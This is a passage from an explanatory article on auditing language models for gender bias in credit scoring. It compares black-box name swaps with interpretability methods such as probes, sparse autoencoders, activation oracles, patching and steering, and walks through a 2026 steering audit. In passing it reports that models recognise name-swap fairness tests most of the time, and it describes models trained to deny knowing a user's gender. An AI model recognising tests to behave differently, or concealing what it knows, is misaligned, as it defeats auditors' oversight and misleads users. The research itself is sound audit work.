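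Similar flip rates don't show that gender has no effect, because paraphrases might flip answers in both directions equally while a gender swap flips them mostly one way. Yang and colleagues tested for direction using short biographies of professors and nurses. In Qwen3-32B, changing a biography to female lowered the logit for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. The effect was highly significant, yet the swap's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than a paraphrase's. Paraphrases can also alter meaning slightly, which makes the baseline too strict. A loan auditor would do best to report both the signed difference and the paraphrase baseline.

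### Proxies, wording and training to the test

The two inputs in a matched pair differ only in the chosen cue, so any other clues to gender stay the same. A career gap, for example, appears in both versions of an application, so the test shows no difference even if the model penalises such gaps and most of the people who have them are women. An auditor can vary the career gap too, but only if they think to do so. Explicit and implicit cues can also give different results, as they did in Cyberey and colleagues' tests for race.

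An auditor can't assume that a result carries over to an untested prompt. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models which pronoun fits a person with a given physical trait. Mentioning gender or phrasing the prompt as a test question made the models favour "they" more and "he" less. Gao and Kreiss also found that small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the measured bias.

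Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models fairness questions in 22 formats, varying how the prompt listed the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For GLM 4.7 Flash, one score for bias about sexual orientation was −0.145 in one format and +0.005 in another, on a scale where zero is fair. Across models and categories, format typically explained 55% to 90% of the variation in a score, depending on the benchmark measure. The calculation compared format only with random variation between repetitions, and chance alone would give format about 19%. The result therefore shows that format matters more than noise, but not that it matters more than the choice of model. The rankings of models also changed with the format, which is more worrying for anyone using such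 scores to choose between models.

Simple rewording seems to distort results less. In *BiAxisBias* (2026), 10.5% of a model's choices changed across three equivalent wordings, compared with 6.3% when the same prompt was run three times, and most wordings left the ranking of models nearly unchanged. Vohra and Ravikiran found no effect of rewording on the racial gap in hiring. Matched pairs help because a wording that raises every applicant's score equally doesn't change the difference between them. But when the models in that study ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's place by 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one. Missing context can matter too. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a finding by Karvonen and Marks that instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring gaps in bare prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic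 detail.

Developers can easily train against a standard name swap, and models can easily recognise one. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it, in their own words, as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked the four applicants equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so recognising the test may not have caused the ties. When the applications also varied in quality, the models gave that description only 2% of the time. An auditor can therefore make the swap much harder to spot by spreading it across applications that differ in other ways.

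## What do the methods that look inside a model measure?

A name swap can show that a model's answer depends on gender, but not how the model gets from the name to the answer. An auditor with internal access can investigate further using readouts (which read activations without changing them), gradients, or interventions. These methods measure different things, so their results can differ for the same model without any of them being wrong.

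A model small enough to work out by hand shows how. Let

y = c + 3 · max(0, g − 2),

where y is an applicant's credit score (higher is better), c is their credit quality, and g is a number for gender, −1 for men and +1 for women. The term max(0, g − 2) stays at zero until g passes 2 and then rises with it. Language models contain many units with a similar bend. No ordinary applicant has a g above 1, so two applicants with the same credit quality always get the same score. Yet the formula would add three points for every unit of g above 2. The pair (c, g) plays the part of an activation, and the formula plays the part of the layers after it.

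### Probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders

The simplest readout is a linear probe. To build one for gender, an auditor collects activations from applications by men and women and looks for a list of weights w that makes h · w high for women and low for men. Logistic regression does this by adjusting w until a probability computed from h · w fits the known labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, also use a shortcut called difference in means:

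w = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it).

One study compared methods on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per test and 144 training examples per concept. Difference in means was among the best at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

In the toy model, a probe predicts g perfectly because g is one of the two numbers in the activation. This accuracy is evidence that the activation contains the applicant's gender, but not that the score depends on it. In this model, the score does not depend on gender.

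In a real model, even the claim that gender is present needs checking. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe may detect something correlated with the concept instead of the concept itself, as word frequency is correlated with part of speech. A gender probe trained on loan applications might be detecting part-time work. A flexible enough probe can also fit noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task to check for this, in which researchers give each word a random label. A probe that learns those labels too is probably memorising words. With matched pairs, it also matters that no test item has a near-twin in the training set. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which compares a probe with a model's own yes-or-no answers, ensures this by putting both versions of a question in the same set, either training or test.

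A model can contain information that it fails to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines runs in which a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one test setting, a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of those runs, compared with about 2% by chance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this under controlled conditions, using synthetic data in which the task did not require a certain property. Probes still decoded the property with high accuracy.

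The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, converts an activation from a middle layer into a score for every vocabulary entry. It needs no training because it uses the matrix that the model applies after its last layer. That matrix also works on middle layers because each layer adds to a running total, so a partial total often resembles the final one. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) also describes the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer.

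If "woman" ranks high halfway through the bank's model, the activation at that point leans towards producing that word. Later layers may still cancel that tendency, and the bank uses only the scores for "Good" and "Bad". The lens also describes an activation in single tokens, so it would probably miss a concept like "returning to work after raising children".

Sparse autoencoders don't require the auditor to name a concept in advance. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after turning it into an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code is very long, but training penalises having many entries active at once. Each entry, or feature, has a strength of σ(h · w + b), where h is the activation, w and b are learned in training, and σ sets low values to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. Models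 seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap, and researchers expect the sparse code to separate them.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that this training rewards only accurate reconstruction. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for its meaning. Researchers grade the label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. That test can't distinguish a label that describes what the feature does from one that describes something correlated with it. For example, a feature labelled "female applicant" might instead respond to mentions of childcare.

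An auditor also can't conclude much from failing to find a gender feature, because these dictionaries have unpredictable gaps. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods for concepts the auditor can already name. The advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody had thought to probe for.

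### Readouts that answer in English

Probes return numbers and autoencoders return lists of features, and a person has to interpret both. Two newer methods train a language model to interpret instead.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add the audited activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

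new h = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The double bars mean a vector's length, so the added vector always has the same length as h, wherever v came from. The oracle learns from about a million examples in which it answers questions about a model's hidden instructions, classifies texts, or predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

One of their tests resembles the loan audit. They used versions of Gemma 2 9B trained to answer as if the user belonged to one gender, and to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The prompts did not reveal the gender, so the oracle had to find it in the activations, which it did more accurately than earlier internal methods. This shows that an oracle can reveal information a model has learned to withhold, but not which of the model's answers depend on that information.

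*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) addresses three weaknesses of activation oracles. Oracles invent details and often give answers too vague to be wrong. They can also succeed by text inversion, which means reconstructing the original text from the activation and answering from that. If an application contains the word "she", an oracle might recover the word and report that the applicant is a woman, which the auditor could have learned by reading the application.

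An oracle's "no" can also be unreliable. Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for flattery of the user, its answers were right only 50% of the time. But its logit for "Yes" minus its logit for "No" was higher for a true case than for a false one 83% of the time, so the logits did contain the information, but the cut-off for answering "Yes" was too high.

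Repeated sampling helps filter out invented answers. On a task of finding a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Checking for agreement does little to catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow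 an accurate reconstruction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

Before the joint training, both copies learn from summaries of ordinary text, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. The finished systems reach 0.6 to 0.8 on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic used one in its checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions sometimes mention a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies it.

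There is some evidence that methods that look inside a model recover more than the model's answers would reveal. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on guessing a blogger's age group or the period of a book. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when given four to eight descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

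Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation. A passport number identifies a person without describing them, and a description could likewise identify an activation while being wrong about what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

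Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions contain many false statements. For example, a description may name a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty. Statements about themes are more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. Deleting a true statement also harms the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true. All these checks concern statements about the input, which a reader can look up. An auditor can verify "the applicant is a woman" in this way, but not "the model doubts her stated income", which is a hypothesis to test with an intervention.

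### Gradients

The oldest gradient method is saliency, which computes how fast the output changes with each number in the input. For an image classifier, this produces a map of the pixels where small changes affect the output most. For a language model, researchers compute the gradient for each token's embedding and combine its values into one score per token. A high score means the output is sensitive to small changes in that embedding, though those changes may not lead toward any real word. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) cite evidence that untrained networks with random weights can produce saliency maps similar to those of trained ones. A plausible map may therefore reflect the input and the network's architecture more than anything the network has learned.

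In the toy model, the gradient of y is 1 with respect to c and 0 with respect to g, for both men and women. The zero supports the claim that a very small change in g would not change any ordinary applicant's score. In this case, a full swap from −1 to +1 doesn't change the score either, so an auditor relying on the gradient would happen to reach the right conclusion.

If the bend came at 0 instead of 2, so that y = c + 3 · max(0, g), the gradient would give the wrong effect of changing g. A man (g = −1) would have a gradient of 0, but changing his g to +1 would raise his score by 3. A woman (g = +1) would have a gradient of 3, so a straight-line estimate of changing her g to −1 would be 3 × (−2) = −6, twice the true change of −3. A later method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path between two inputs. On the path from −1 to +1, the gradient is 0 for the first half and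 3 for the second, so the average is 1.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct change of 3. However, the auditor must compute the gradient at many points.

Saliency scores individual pixels or tokens, but an auditor usually wants to know about a concept. Kim and colleagues addressed this with concept activation vectors. They collect examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, along with random images, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at layer l. The vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary points towards the concept. For an input x with activation f(x), the sensitivity of class k to the concept is the directional derivative

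S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where h is the rest of the network, from layer l up to the logit for class k. In words, it is the rate at which the logit for "zebra" rises as the activation moves towards "striped". The steering vectors in the 2026 audit are directions of the same general sort, but the auditor moves along them by a real distance instead of an infinitesimal one.

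To summarise a class, Kim and colleagues report the fraction of its inputs for which S(x) is positive. This fraction doesn't reflect the size of the effect. Suppose moving towards "female" raises the logit for "Good" at a rate of 0.001 for 900 applicants and lowers it at a rate of 1 for the other 100. The score is 0.9, which looks like a strong preference for women, but the average derivative is about −0.1. Kim and colleagues note that the measure could include magnitude, and an auditor of lending decisions should use one that does.

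Any set of examples yields a vector, even if that vector is meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This filters out results that arise by chance, but it doesn't correct a bias in the concept's own examples. In the toy model, suppose the women in the examples have an average credit quality 0.2 higher than the men. The difference in means is then 0.2 in c and 2 in g. After scaling to length 1, the derivative of y along this "gender" direction is about 0.1 for every applicant. The score would therefore be 1, the maximum, even though gender has no effect on the model's output.

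Such mixtures occur. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by how close they were to a vector for "CEO", the three closest were pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits in the CEO photographs.

Today, researchers often use gradients as a cheap stand-in for interventions. The intervention in question is activation patching, which copies one component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each component by estimating all the effects together:

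estimated effect = (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient.

The shortcut can be inaccurate because it relies on straight-line estimates. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested it on sentences in which one person gives another an object and the model must name the recipient. They made 100 pairs of these sentences by swapping the two names. For the feed-forward steps of GPT-2 Large, the estimates had almost no correlation with the results of real patching (0.006).

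Their alternative, relevance patching, keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique works backwards from the output, dividing its value among each layer's inputs so that the total stays roughly constant. It holds fixed some quantities that a gradient would let vary, such as the attention weights and the scale factors that keep activations at a standard size. The correlation in the same test rose to 0.956, with a similar amount of computation. But relevance patching is still an estimate made from one starting point. In the toy model, it gives 0 for g, as the gradient does, and it would still give 0 for a man if the bend moved to 0.

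Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, compared what gradients and readouts respond to. They trained small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used a few of ten named fields, such as a car's colour. For 80 of the models, they scored the importance of five fields with several methods, then examined what explained the variation in the scores.

| Method | Variation explained by which field it was | Further variation explained by whether the hidden rule used the field |
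|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |

Scores from sparse autoencoders were also almost unrelated to the hidden rules. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track the decision while the other readouts mostly track the content of the input. But the comparison somewhat favours gradients. The logit-lens score was the logit of the field's own name, which would be expected to depend on the field, and the autoencoder scores relied on labels that mentioned the field. Tiwari and colleagues found a probe much more useful once they also considered how active each feature was, so a better scoring method might narrow the gap here too. Still, relevance patching did well on fields with only two possible values, even though an infinitesimal change to such a field has no real counterpart. This is encouraging for auditors who lack the resources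 to run a full set of interventions.

### Patching and ablation

Activation patching itself starts with two runs. For the bank's model, the auditor submits the male and female versions of an application and saves the activations from both. The auditor then repeats the male run but, at one layer and token, overwrites the activation with the one from the female run and lets the remaining layers finish. Averaged over many pairs, the effect of a component is

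effect = output(male run with the female activation) − output(male run).

If patching one component moves the score most of the way to the female version's score, that component carries most of the difference. If the score doesn't change, the difference may pass through another component, or it may not affect the score. The matched-pair test distinguishes these cases because it includes the effects of all components.

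Patching −1 with +1 in the toy model changes y by 0. This supports the claim that the difference in g between ordinary men and women doesn't affect the score. This change in y comes closer than any other number from the toy model to measuring whether an invariance requirement is met.

Patching can also test a specific explanation. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude Haiku 3.5, which answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested that it first activates a feature for Texas. When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the model would probably have answered differently. Šekrst and Geld add that the features came from a simplified copy trained to imitate the model, so the original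 may not work in the same steps. Preparing such a map also took a lot of human effort for each prompt.

A patch uses values from real runs, but it can combine them in ways that no real run would. For example, the patched activation may encode a woman while activations at other tokens still encode a man. *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses a narrower patch that exchanges only the activation's coordinate along one chosen direction. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the result is easier to attribute to the concept, provided the direction correctly represents that concept.

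Ablation removes information instead of replacing it. The auditor sets a component to zero or to its average, or subtracts the part of an activation h that lies along a direction v of length 1, leaving h − (h · v)v. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes how Elazar and colleagues combined ablation with probing in 2021. They used a probe to find the direction that encodes a property, removed that direction, and measured how much the model's performance fell.

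*Probing the Probing Paradigm* argues that the two possible outcomes of removing a property from a model are not equally informative. If the model performs as well without the property, it did not need it. If performance falls, the property may have mattered, or the removal may have damaged something else. The first conclusion holds only if the property was removed everywhere. In a model that computes max(a, b), where a and b both equal 1 and both encode gender, setting either one to 0 changes nothing because the other is still 1. In the original toy model, setting g to 0 also leaves y unchanged for everyone, but g appears only once, so it is correct to conclude that the model did not need it.

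### Separating direct and indirect effects

The use of patching to study gender bias goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which borrowed mediation analysis from the study of medical treatments. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. In a language model, the aspirin corresponds to a neuron, which is one number in an activation, or to an attention head, one of the parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens.

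In their worked example, the model continues the sentence "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time. The ratio r is 3.1 / 22.4, or 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and r rises to 13.1. Vig and colleagues define three effects:

- Total effect: r(man) / r(nurse) − 1, here 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.
- Direct effect: the same calculation with the word changed to "man" but the chosen neuron or head held at its value for "nurse".
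- Indirect effect: the same calculation with the word left as "nurse" but the neuron or head set to its value for "man".

A large indirect effect means changing this component alone makes the model continue the sentence more as if it were about a man. A large direct effect means much of the change reaches the output without passing through this component.

When the smallest standard version of GPT-2 processed sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different occupations, changing 10 of its 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. For sentences about a single occupation, changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing them all. Most of the important heads were in the middle layers, while most of the important neurons were in the embeddings and the first layer. An auditor who examined only one of these locations, or only one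 kind of component, would have missed some of the important heads or neurons.

Examining neurons one at a time would also have been misleading, because their separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues interpret this as neurons reinforcing each other. Part of the gap may come from measuring effects as a ratio. Two neurons that each triple r have separate effects of 2 each and a joint effect of 3 × 3 − 1 = 8, even if they work independently. For attention heads, the separate effects added up to within about 11% of the joint effect.

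The total effect also captures more than bias. A model with no stereotype about nurses would have r = 1 for the original sentence, but it should still give "he" a high probability after "man". If r rose to 13.1, as before, the total effect would be 12.1, so only the part of a total effect above 12.1 reflects a stereotype. A loan audit avoids this problem because gender should not affect the risk score, so the total effect should be zero.

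### Steering

Steering pushes an activation along a concept direction with a strength, α, that the auditor chooses. The auditor can test a range of strengths, which can reveal effects too weak to appear in a single patch. Each result measures the effect of a change of that particular size.

Pushing g to 4 in the toy model raises y by 3 × (4 − 2) = 6. This supports the claim that the model contains a route from g to the score that a large enough g would activate, but not the claim that the model scores men and women differently. An auditor who started from a woman's +1 and divided the change by the distance of 3 would report a sensitivity of 2 points per unit, although every ordinary applicant's score has a sensitivity of 0. Trying several strengths would expose the problem, because pushing g to 2 adds nothing, to 3 adds three points, and to 4 adds six.

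The unused route could still matter if an unusual application drives g past 2, or if the bank trains the model further and moves the bend. A cautious auditor could report the route as a potential weakness, separately from the finding that ordinary applicants are unaffected.

Much of the research on steering aims to control models rather than audit them. Wu and colleagues, for example, choose α by trying several strengths and keeping the one that gives the best combination of expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. This makes sense for control, but in an audit it would risk selecting whichever strength has the largest effect, so Cyberey and colleagues tie their strengths to a range that they measure on the model itself.

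Steering can also test the descriptions that a natural-language autoencoder produces. In one example, the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was preparing to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with other words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

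In another experiment, a similar edit changed which answers the description said would earn a reward, and Claude's choices changed as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the description as revealing what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but point out that the push would have the same effect if the state represented the instructions or was simply a leaning towards one answer. The same caution applies to the bank's model. If a push along a "gender" direction changes the risk score, the direction affects the score, but the auditor still has to show that it represents gender and not something correlated with it, such as part-time work.

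### What each method needs and where it misleads

The methods differ a lot in what they require of an auditor. A probe needs only saved activations, while an oracle needs a copy of the model that the auditor can train. Training an oracle takes fairly little compute. Karvonen and colleagues report 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on a newer processor for a model with 70 billion.

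| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Typical false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Whether a simple classifier can recover a concept | Activations, labelled examples | "The model uses gender because a probe can find it" |
| Logit lens | Which tokens a middle-layer activation leans towards | Activations, the final conversion matrix | "The model will act on this word" |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which learned features are active | Activations from a large body of text | "The label describes what the feature does" |
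| Activation oracle | A trained model's answer to a question about an activation | Activations, a trainable copy of the model | "The answer came from the model's reasoning", when it came from the input text |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A description from which another model can rebuild the activation | Activations, two trainable copies of the model | "A good reconstruction makes the description true" |
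| Saliency | The output's response to a tiny change in each input number | Gradients | "A zero gradient means the input doesn't matter" |
| Concept activation vector | The output's response to a tiny step towards a concept | Activations, gradients, examples of the concept | "A high score means a large effect" |
| Attribution and relevance patching | An estimate of what patching each component would do | Activations, gradients or modified backward passes | "The estimate is as good as a real patch" |
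| Activation patching and mediation | The effect of giving a component its value from another run | Reading and changing activations | "No effect here means no effect anywhere" |
| Ablation | The effect of removing a component or direction | Changing activations | "Performance fell, so the model needed this concept" |
| Steering | The effect of a push of a chosen size and direction | Changing activations, a concept direction | "The model treats ordinary men and women differently" |

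## How does a sensitivity audit with steering vectors work, and what did it find?

To turn steering into an audit, someone has to decide which direction to use, how far to push, and how large an effect counts as a failure. Cyberey and colleagues published a procedure for this in January 2026 and later revised it. For the bank's model, its six steps are:

1. Determine the context, here a bank rating loan applicants.
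2. Define the requirements, here that gender must not affect the rating.
3. Write the test templates. For the loan audit, these are the written applicant profiles, with the gender set to "unknown".
4. Extract a steering vector for gender, using texts that need have nothing to do with loans.
5. Steer. The auditor runs each application several times, pushing the activations towards "female" or "male" by different amounts, and records the probability of "Bad".
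6. Assess compliance. The auditor calculates how steeply that probability changes with the push, averages over the applicants and compares the result with a threshold, ε.

Steps 1 to 3 depend on judgement about the bank, its customers and the law, while steps 4 and 5 are mostly computation. The text of each application stays the same in step 5, so any change in the score must come from the push.

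### Finding the gender direction

The simplest way to find a gender direction is difference in means, which is also used to build probes. It needs labelled texts, and it gives a text with a faint hint of gender as much weight as one entirely about a woman. *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) proposed weighted mean difference, which uses the model's own answers instead of labels.

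They took sentences that ChatGPT had written with gender-coded words, and swapped explicitly gendered terms for neutral ones in half of them. They then asked the model which gender each sentence mentioned, and started its answer with words such as "The gender mentioned is". The next token gives each sentence a disparity score,

s = P(female words) − P(male words),

where the female words include "she", "woman" and "girl". A score near 1 means the model is about to answer "female", and a score near −1 means it is about to answer "male". Sentences between −0.05 and 0.05 count as neutral.

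At each layer, the method averages the neutral sentences' last-token activations to get a neutral point, h₀. It then averages the female-leaning sentences' distances from that point, weighted by their scores:

v_F = Σ s(h − h₀) / Σ s.

It calculates v_M for the male-leaning sentences in the same way, scales both vectors to length 1, and subtracts v_M from v_F.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one for gender and one for sport. Two female-leaning sentences lie at (4, 0) and (1, 4) from the neutral point, and their scores are 0.9 and 0.1. Their plain average is (2.5, 2), which is nearly as much about sport as about gender. Weighting them by score gives (3.7, 0.4), which removes most of the sport component.

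The weighting may matter less in practice than this example suggests. In most of the eight models tested, the scores clustered around −1, 0 and 1, so most sentences in a group would have had similar weights. Still, the new vectors tracked the models' answers more closely than difference in means did in six models, and about equally well in the other two. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between a sentence's position along the vector and its disparity score was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for difference in means. Because the scores form three clusters, a high correlation mainly shows that the vector separates female, neutral and male texts, and is weaker evidence that a text halfway along the vector is half as female.

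The method uses the layer where the vector's classification of new sentences best matches the model's answers, excluding the last 5% of layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 25 of 32. Because the model is about to name a gender at this point, the direction might represent "answer with a female word" instead of "this text is about a woman". A test on Alibaba's small Qwen-1.8B model partly addresses this concern. The researchers asked it what job a named person does, without mentioning gender. Feminine names moved the activation towards the female end, masculine names moved it towards the male end, and gender-neutral names usually stayed closest to the middle.

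### Steering from a neutral point

An application can hint at gender even when it states none, so adding the same push to every application would leave them at different points along the gender direction. The 2026 audit therefore removes whatever already lies along that direction before adding the chosen amount:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λkv̂, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂.

Here v̂ is the gender direction with length 1, and ρ is how far the activation h already lies from the neutral point towards "female". The strength λ runs from −1 (male) to 1 (female), and k converts it into a distance. If ρ is 3 and k is 5, setting λ to 1 moves the activation by −3 + 5 = 2, and setting it to −1 moves it by −3 − 5 = −8. Either way, the activation ends up 5 from neutral. The software does this at one layer for every token, with a separate ρ for each.

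To set k, Cyberey and colleagues use a second set of gendered sentences. They take the 90th percentile of the female-leaning group and the 10th percentile of the male-leaning group, first for the positions along the vector and then for the disparity scores. Then

k = (range of positions) / (range of disparity scores).

If the positions run from −9 to 9 and the scores from −0.9 to 0.9, k is 18 / 1.8 = 10. A λ of 1 then pushes an activation slightly further than a strongly female sentence would, which seems reasonable. But if the model is less certain, and the same positions go with scores from −0.3 to 0.3, k is 18 / 0.6 = 30, and a λ of 1 pushes the activation more than three times as far as a strongly female sentence would. This is probably a minor problem for gender, because most models identify it confidently. It could be a larger one for race, which is harder to infer from a sentence.

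The sentences that set the scale also differ from loan applications because they are about gender and stop just before the word that would name it. A 300-token application that contains the word "female" once may not shift the activation at any token as far as those sentences do, and it is unlikely to shift the activations at all 300 tokens that far. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences may not represent the inputs of a real audit.

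Cyberey and colleagues had found such a mismatch in earlier work, when they reused a gender vector on a fill-in-the-pronoun task in 2025. Most of Qwen-1.8B's activations lay on the female side of the neutral point, including many for sentences where the model was more likely to produce a male pronoun. They improved the results by recalculating the neutral point from a third of the new task's sentences. A loan auditor could likewise recalculate it from the loan applications, and could set k from the distance between versions that state "male" and versions that state "female".

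Subtracting ρ may also leave some gender information behind. In the 2025 tests, removing the gender direction reduced the typical size of the disparity score from 0.50 to 0.07 in Mistral's Ministral-8B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. One direction captured only part of what Llama used to identify gender, and Llama also had the largest effect in the loan audit. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited by its assumption that a model represents a concept along a straight line, and they cite evidence that some concepts need several dimensions.

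### Turning the outputs into a score

Suppose steering the loan applications gives these invented averages:

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "Bad" | 43% | 42% | 40% | 38.5% | 37.5% |

The sensitivity score is the slope of the straight line that best fits these points. The λ values average zero, so the slope is the sum of each λ times its probability, divided by the sum of the squares of λ:

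(−43 − 21 + 0 + 19.25 + 37.5) / (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) = −7.25 / 2.5 = −2.9.

The probability of "Bad" falls by 2.9 percentage points for each unit of λ. The model meets the invariance requirement if the size of this slope is below ε.

One unit of λ covers the distance from neutral to one end. Going from the male end to the female end takes two units, which in the example lowers the probability by 5.5 points, close to twice the slope. A black-box group difference already compares female with male, so an auditor should double the slope before comparing the two. Cyberey and colleagues present them side by side without doubling and call both "bias scores". An earlier version of their paper also described Llama's slope of about 5 as men being 5% more likely than women to get a "Bad" rating. The revised version calls it a 5% higher sensitivity score, which is safer but still easy to misread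 as the gap between men and women.

The slope also doesn't show the shape of the response. If the five probabilities were 43%, 41%, 40%, 41% and 43%, the slope would be zero and the model would pass, even though a push in either direction makes applicants look riskier. Cyberey and colleagues plot the output at each strength, so readers can check for this. Their argument that starting from the neutral point leaves the slope unchanged holds only if the response is a straight line.

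### What the audit found for loans

The study covers four simulated decisions.

| Task | Decision | Test material | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Good or bad risk | 1,000 German loan profiles | Probability of "Bad" |
| Trials | Convict or acquit; life or death | 500 pairs of sentences in two dialects | Share of convictions or death sentences over five runs per prompt |
| Admissions | Admit or reject | Grades, activities, recommendation letters, university and first name | Probability of "Yes" |
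| Medical exam | One of four answers | Exam questions with the patient's gender or ethnicity changed | Probability of the correct answer |

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, along with specialised models for three of the tasks: Fin-Llama3 for finance, Saul-7B for law and Med-Llama3 for medicine. All are open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

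For credit scoring, the audit compared steering with simply swapping the stated gender. It also repeated the steering with a second vector, from a dataset in which people wrote texts as themselves and as someone of another race. That dataset also records the writers' gender. In the table below, a negative number means that the model rates women as less risky than men.

| Model | Explicit gender swap (points) | Slope, first vector | Slope, second vector | First slope doubled |
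|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.82 | −10.2 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −0.93 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.78 | −1.17 | −1.30 | −2.3 |
| Fin-Llama3 | +1.10 | −3.66 | −2.15 | −7.3 |

Llama is the clearest case of a model that looks nearly fair under the usual test but strongly biased under steering. Steering also has a large effect on Fin-Llama3, in the opposite direction to its explicit swap. But Fin-Llama3 is a Llama 3 model with further training, so these two results aren't fully independent. For Qwen, the explicit swap and the doubled slope are close. The paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for Qwen on this task, so small differences for that model deserve little weight.

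A model might respond more to steering than to the word "female" for several reasons. Cyberey and colleagues argue that a stated gender is only one cue among many, and that the vector also captures the others. Alternatively, the steering may be stronger than any effect a loan application would produce, or the vector may contain something besides gender.

### Checking the loan result with names

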